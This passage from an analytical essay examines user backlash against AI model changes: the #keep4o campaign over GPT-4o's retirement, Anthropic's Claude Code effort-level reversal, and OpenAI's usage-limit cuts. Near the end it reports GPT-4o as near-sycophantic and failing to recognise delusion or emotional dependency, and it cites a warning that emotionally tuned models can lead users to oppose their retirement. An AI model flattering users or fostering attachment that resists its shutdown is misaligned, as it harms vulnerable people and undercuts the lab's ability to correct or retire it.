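Users also objected to having no say. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% contained claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Nearly all of the difference came from the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed". About half of these contained claims about rights, while the 41 posts with milder language were no more likely than average to contain them. Lai treats this as only suggestive because it rests on so few posts. People who already think in terms of rights may also be more likely to write "forced".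 If the pattern is real, though, a lab could avoid some of the anger by keeping the old model available for a while, even without improving the new one.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Wu sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement (a post could have two reasons). Alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts that were clear enough to classify.

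Another 8% were mainly about changes such as routing and safety settings, which users often blamed for making GPT-4o worse while it was still available. They had some grounds for this, since OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that it could move an emotional conversation to another model whatever the user had selected. Someone who chose GPT-4o and noticed a colder tone halfway through a chat may have been talking to GPT-5. Altman had promised seven weeks earlier to make the active model clearer, but in these conversations users had to ask which model they were using.

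### Why the second protest failed

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that feedback from the first protest had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that users could now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around the retirement, above their previous high in August 2025.

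The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* points out that 0.1% of more than 800 million weekly users is around 800,000 people. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI's percentage was for daily use and OpenAI didn't give a total. Free users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, so including them lowered the percentage. If 5% of users had been paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would have been 2% of those who could choose it, which is still a small minority.

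The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection amount to less than 1% of that minority of 800,000 people, and they wrote about ten posts each. Nobody surveyed the other 99%, who may have cared just as much or may never have changed an old setting.

OpenAI's position had changed since August, when it removed GPT-4o without warning. Altman soon called the sudden removal a mistake, according to Platformer, and reversing it was easy because the model was still running for developers. By February, OpenAI had announced the date and built what it considered a replacement, and most users had moved to it. OpenAI also had a safety reason to retire the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that critics had found one version of GPT-4o so agreeable that it was almost sycophantic, and that OpenAI had withdrawn that version in April 2025.

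The first protest gave GPT-4o's users about six more months with the model and probably changed later models. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that complaints about removed features fell after GPT-5.1 came out, although they describe users as calming down more than becoming enthusiastic. Some users would have calmed down without the new model.

The "plenty of notice" turned out to be 15 days. Platformer had argued after the GPT-5 launch that people deserve at least several months. OpenAI later came closer by giving o3 users 90 days in May 2026, but it gave GPT-4.5 users 30. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give these dates but don't explain why the periods differ or whether the protests affected them.

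### Faster answers or better ones

With GPT-4o, the company and the protesters wanted different things. Claude Code's default effort level was a harder case because users' complaints conflicted. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium in March 2026 because users complained about long waits and heavy token use. It restored the high default 34 days later in response to complaints about lower intelligence, although most users had stayed on medium.

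The complaints about waiting showed that very long delays were a problem for some people, but not that everyone wanted less thinking. A clearer progress display, or a limit on the longest runs, might have helped those people without changing anyone else's answers.

The complaints about intelligence were also hard to interpret, because some of the people asking for more effort were probably seeing the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. The bug began on March 26, and Anthropic didn't fix it until three days after raising the default effort level again. But Anthropic says users also told it they would rather have more intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks, a preference the bug doesn't explain.

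Most people stayed on medium, but this is weak evidence that they preferred it, because people tend to leave defaults alone. For example, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could choose a reasoning model before GPT-5, but only 7% did so on a given day. That rose to 24% once the router could choose for them.

Both groups of complainers may have been right about their own work. High effort saves a user time overall when

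reduction in failure rate × time lost to a failure > extra waiting time

Suppose that high effort adds three minutes to a task and cuts the failure rate by two percentage points. It saves time on average only if a failure wastes more than 150 minutes. Suppose also that ten users each do one task. For nine of them, a failure wastes 30 minutes, so high effort makes each of them 2.4 minutes worse off on average. The tenth is working on a large system where a failure wastes 25 hours, so high effort saves that user 27 minutes on average. The group as a whole saves about five minutes on average with high effort, even though nine of the ten users would be better off with medium effort.

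In this invented example, Anthropic would favor medium if it counted the users who stay on the default, but high if it counted angry posts, because the tenth user has three lost working days to complain about. To choose well, Anthropic would have to know how many people gain from each setting and how much they gain. It could learn some of this by randomly assigning users one of the two defaults and checking weeks later how much of the code had needed repair.

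OpenAI faced the same choice in ChatGPT and decided differently. On January 10, 2026, it reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2's Standard and Light settings because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It didn't say how. Users notice a slow answer at once but may not discover a wrong one for days, so behavior measured soon after an answer will tend to favor speed.

OpenAI also reduced the Extended setting by accident and restored it 25 days later. Its release notes describe the January changes only in an entry dated February 4. Users who chose Extended and suspected in January that it was thinking less were right. OpenAI kept the lower Standard setting, which it had cut slightly again the day before. In effect, it gave more thinking to people who had chosen it and left everyone else with faster answers. Anthropic gave everyone more thinking by default and let people choose less.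 That may suit a programming tool better, since a bad edit can do much more harm than a bad paragraph.

### What Anthropic promised to change

Anthropic announced several new procedures along with its account of the Claude Code faults. Outsiders can check only some of them.

| Promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| More staff will use exactly the version of Claude Code that customers get | Nothing |
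| A broad set of tests for each model before every change to Claude Code's system prompt | Whether the prompt changed, but not whether Anthropic ran the tests |
| Prompt changes meant for one model will apply only to that model | Partly, by comparing the prompts different models receive |
| Trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence | Partly, by comparing many accounts over time |
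| A better automated code reviewer, which customers will also get | How well the customers' version works |
| Explanations on X and GitHub | Everything Anthropic posts, but not what it leaves out |
| Reset usage limits for all subscribers | Fully, since each subscriber could see it |

The reset was the easiest promise to check, but it was compensation and did nothing to prevent another fault. Users mostly can't see whether Anthropic keeps the more useful promises. If more staff had been using the public version, they might have found the reasoning bug sooner, because an internal-only experiment was one of the things that made it hard to reproduce. Broader tests would probably have caught the word limits in the system prompt, since a broader set caught them afterward.

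Anthropic also tried its automated reviewer on the code that had introduced the reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but the test covered a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company didn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

Anthropic already knew from its tests that medium effort reduced intelligence somewhat, but it misjudged how much users would mind, so it could not have settled the default effort level by testing alone. A gradual rollout could have revealed the misjudgment while fewer people were affected. It would also have given some colleagues different versions of Claude Code on the same day, which is one reason users suspect secret changes.

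### Reproducible reports and mass complaints

Reproducible reports helped Anthropic find the Claude Code faults, because an engineer can rerun a session if the report includes the prompt, the version and the transcript.

A reproducible Codex report by johnzfitch exposed a regression that OpenAI's investigation had missed. But OpenAI might never have started that investigation without the public complaints, since its measurements looked normal. Mass complaints can persuade a company to assign engineers to a problem, and reproducible reports give those engineers something specific to investigate.

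Heavy users are well placed to write such reports, partly because they run into rare faults more often. If a bug affects one session in 500, someone with ten sessions in a fortnight has a 2% chance of encountering it, while someone with 200 has a 33% chance. Heavy users also use a product in ways its makers may not test, such as returning to a session after lunch.

Nontechnical reports can be useful too. Willison, who has tested many models, admitted that he wouldn't know how to test "emotional nuance", the quality that one Reddit user missed in GPT-5. Altman seemed surprised by how attached people were to particular models. The #keep4o posts were poor bug reports, but OpenAI learned from them about a use of its product that its benchmarks had largely missed.

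### Who gets heard

Power users who pay a flat monthly fee are expensive to serve, so a company may want to limit their usage. Constantin's *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500 plan and said it would halve the usage included in its $200 plan from October 30. Subscribers complained for a month, and OpenAI canceled the cut the day before it was due. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company also doubled the Work and Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 plans and raised the allowance of newer $200 subscribers to match that of older ones.

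McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, credits the backlash for the reversal. It very likely mattered, though cheaper computing or fear of losing customers to a competitor may have made the decision easier. These subscribers also had an advantage over people who complain about quality, because OpenAI had told them about the change by email and they didn't have to prove it.

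People on the cheaper Plus plan got nothing, and some asked why OpenAI had left them out again, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT额度官宣翻倍，但免费重置可能要没了* (2026). They also pay, and they probably far outnumber the subscribers who did get something.

| Decision | What the company did after complaints | Time until it acted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o, August 2025 | Promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers | About a day |
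| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, February 2026 | Kept to its decision | – |
| Anthropic lowers Claude Code's default effort, March 2026 | Restored high effort | 34 days |
| OpenAI plans to halve usage on the $200 plan, September 2026 | Canceled the cut | 30 days |

In all three successful cases, the company could undo its decision by changing a setting, a menu or a usage limit, without training a new model. The successful complaints also asked for something specific that paying customers had recently had. This suggests that a request to restore an old default has a better chance than a general request to make the model good again. But four well-known cases can't prove a rule, and people are more likely to remember a reversal than a complaint that a company ignored.

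### When giving in could be a mistake

Labs have corrected real errors by responding to complaints. Anthropic's lower default had made Claude Code worse for people doing difficult work, and OpenAI had taken away tools that people relied on for their jobs without a day's warning. A company that trusted only its own tests would have learned of either problem later, or perhaps never.

Complaints can lead a lab to keep a behavior it has good reason to remove. Before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The model may have been harming some of the people who were most upset about losing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, so the attachment is itself a safety concern. If so, a lab that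 keeps the model people defend most fiercely could be keeping the one that made them most dependent.

A company could abuse this argument to dismiss any complaint from someone who likes its product. Many #keep4o users had ordinary reasons for wanting the model, such as creative work, and some said it had helped them through anxiety or depression. Their posts can't show whether it did. To find out, researchers would need to follow the health of both people who switched models and people who didn't over time.

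A lab can also take a complaint seriously without doing what users ask. Willison reports that Casey Fiesler, a professor, thought ChatGPT should be much more careful with personal advice. But she also warned that people who already rely on it for such advice could suffer if it suddenly stopped. Giving users longer notice would reduce that harm even if the lab still retired the model.
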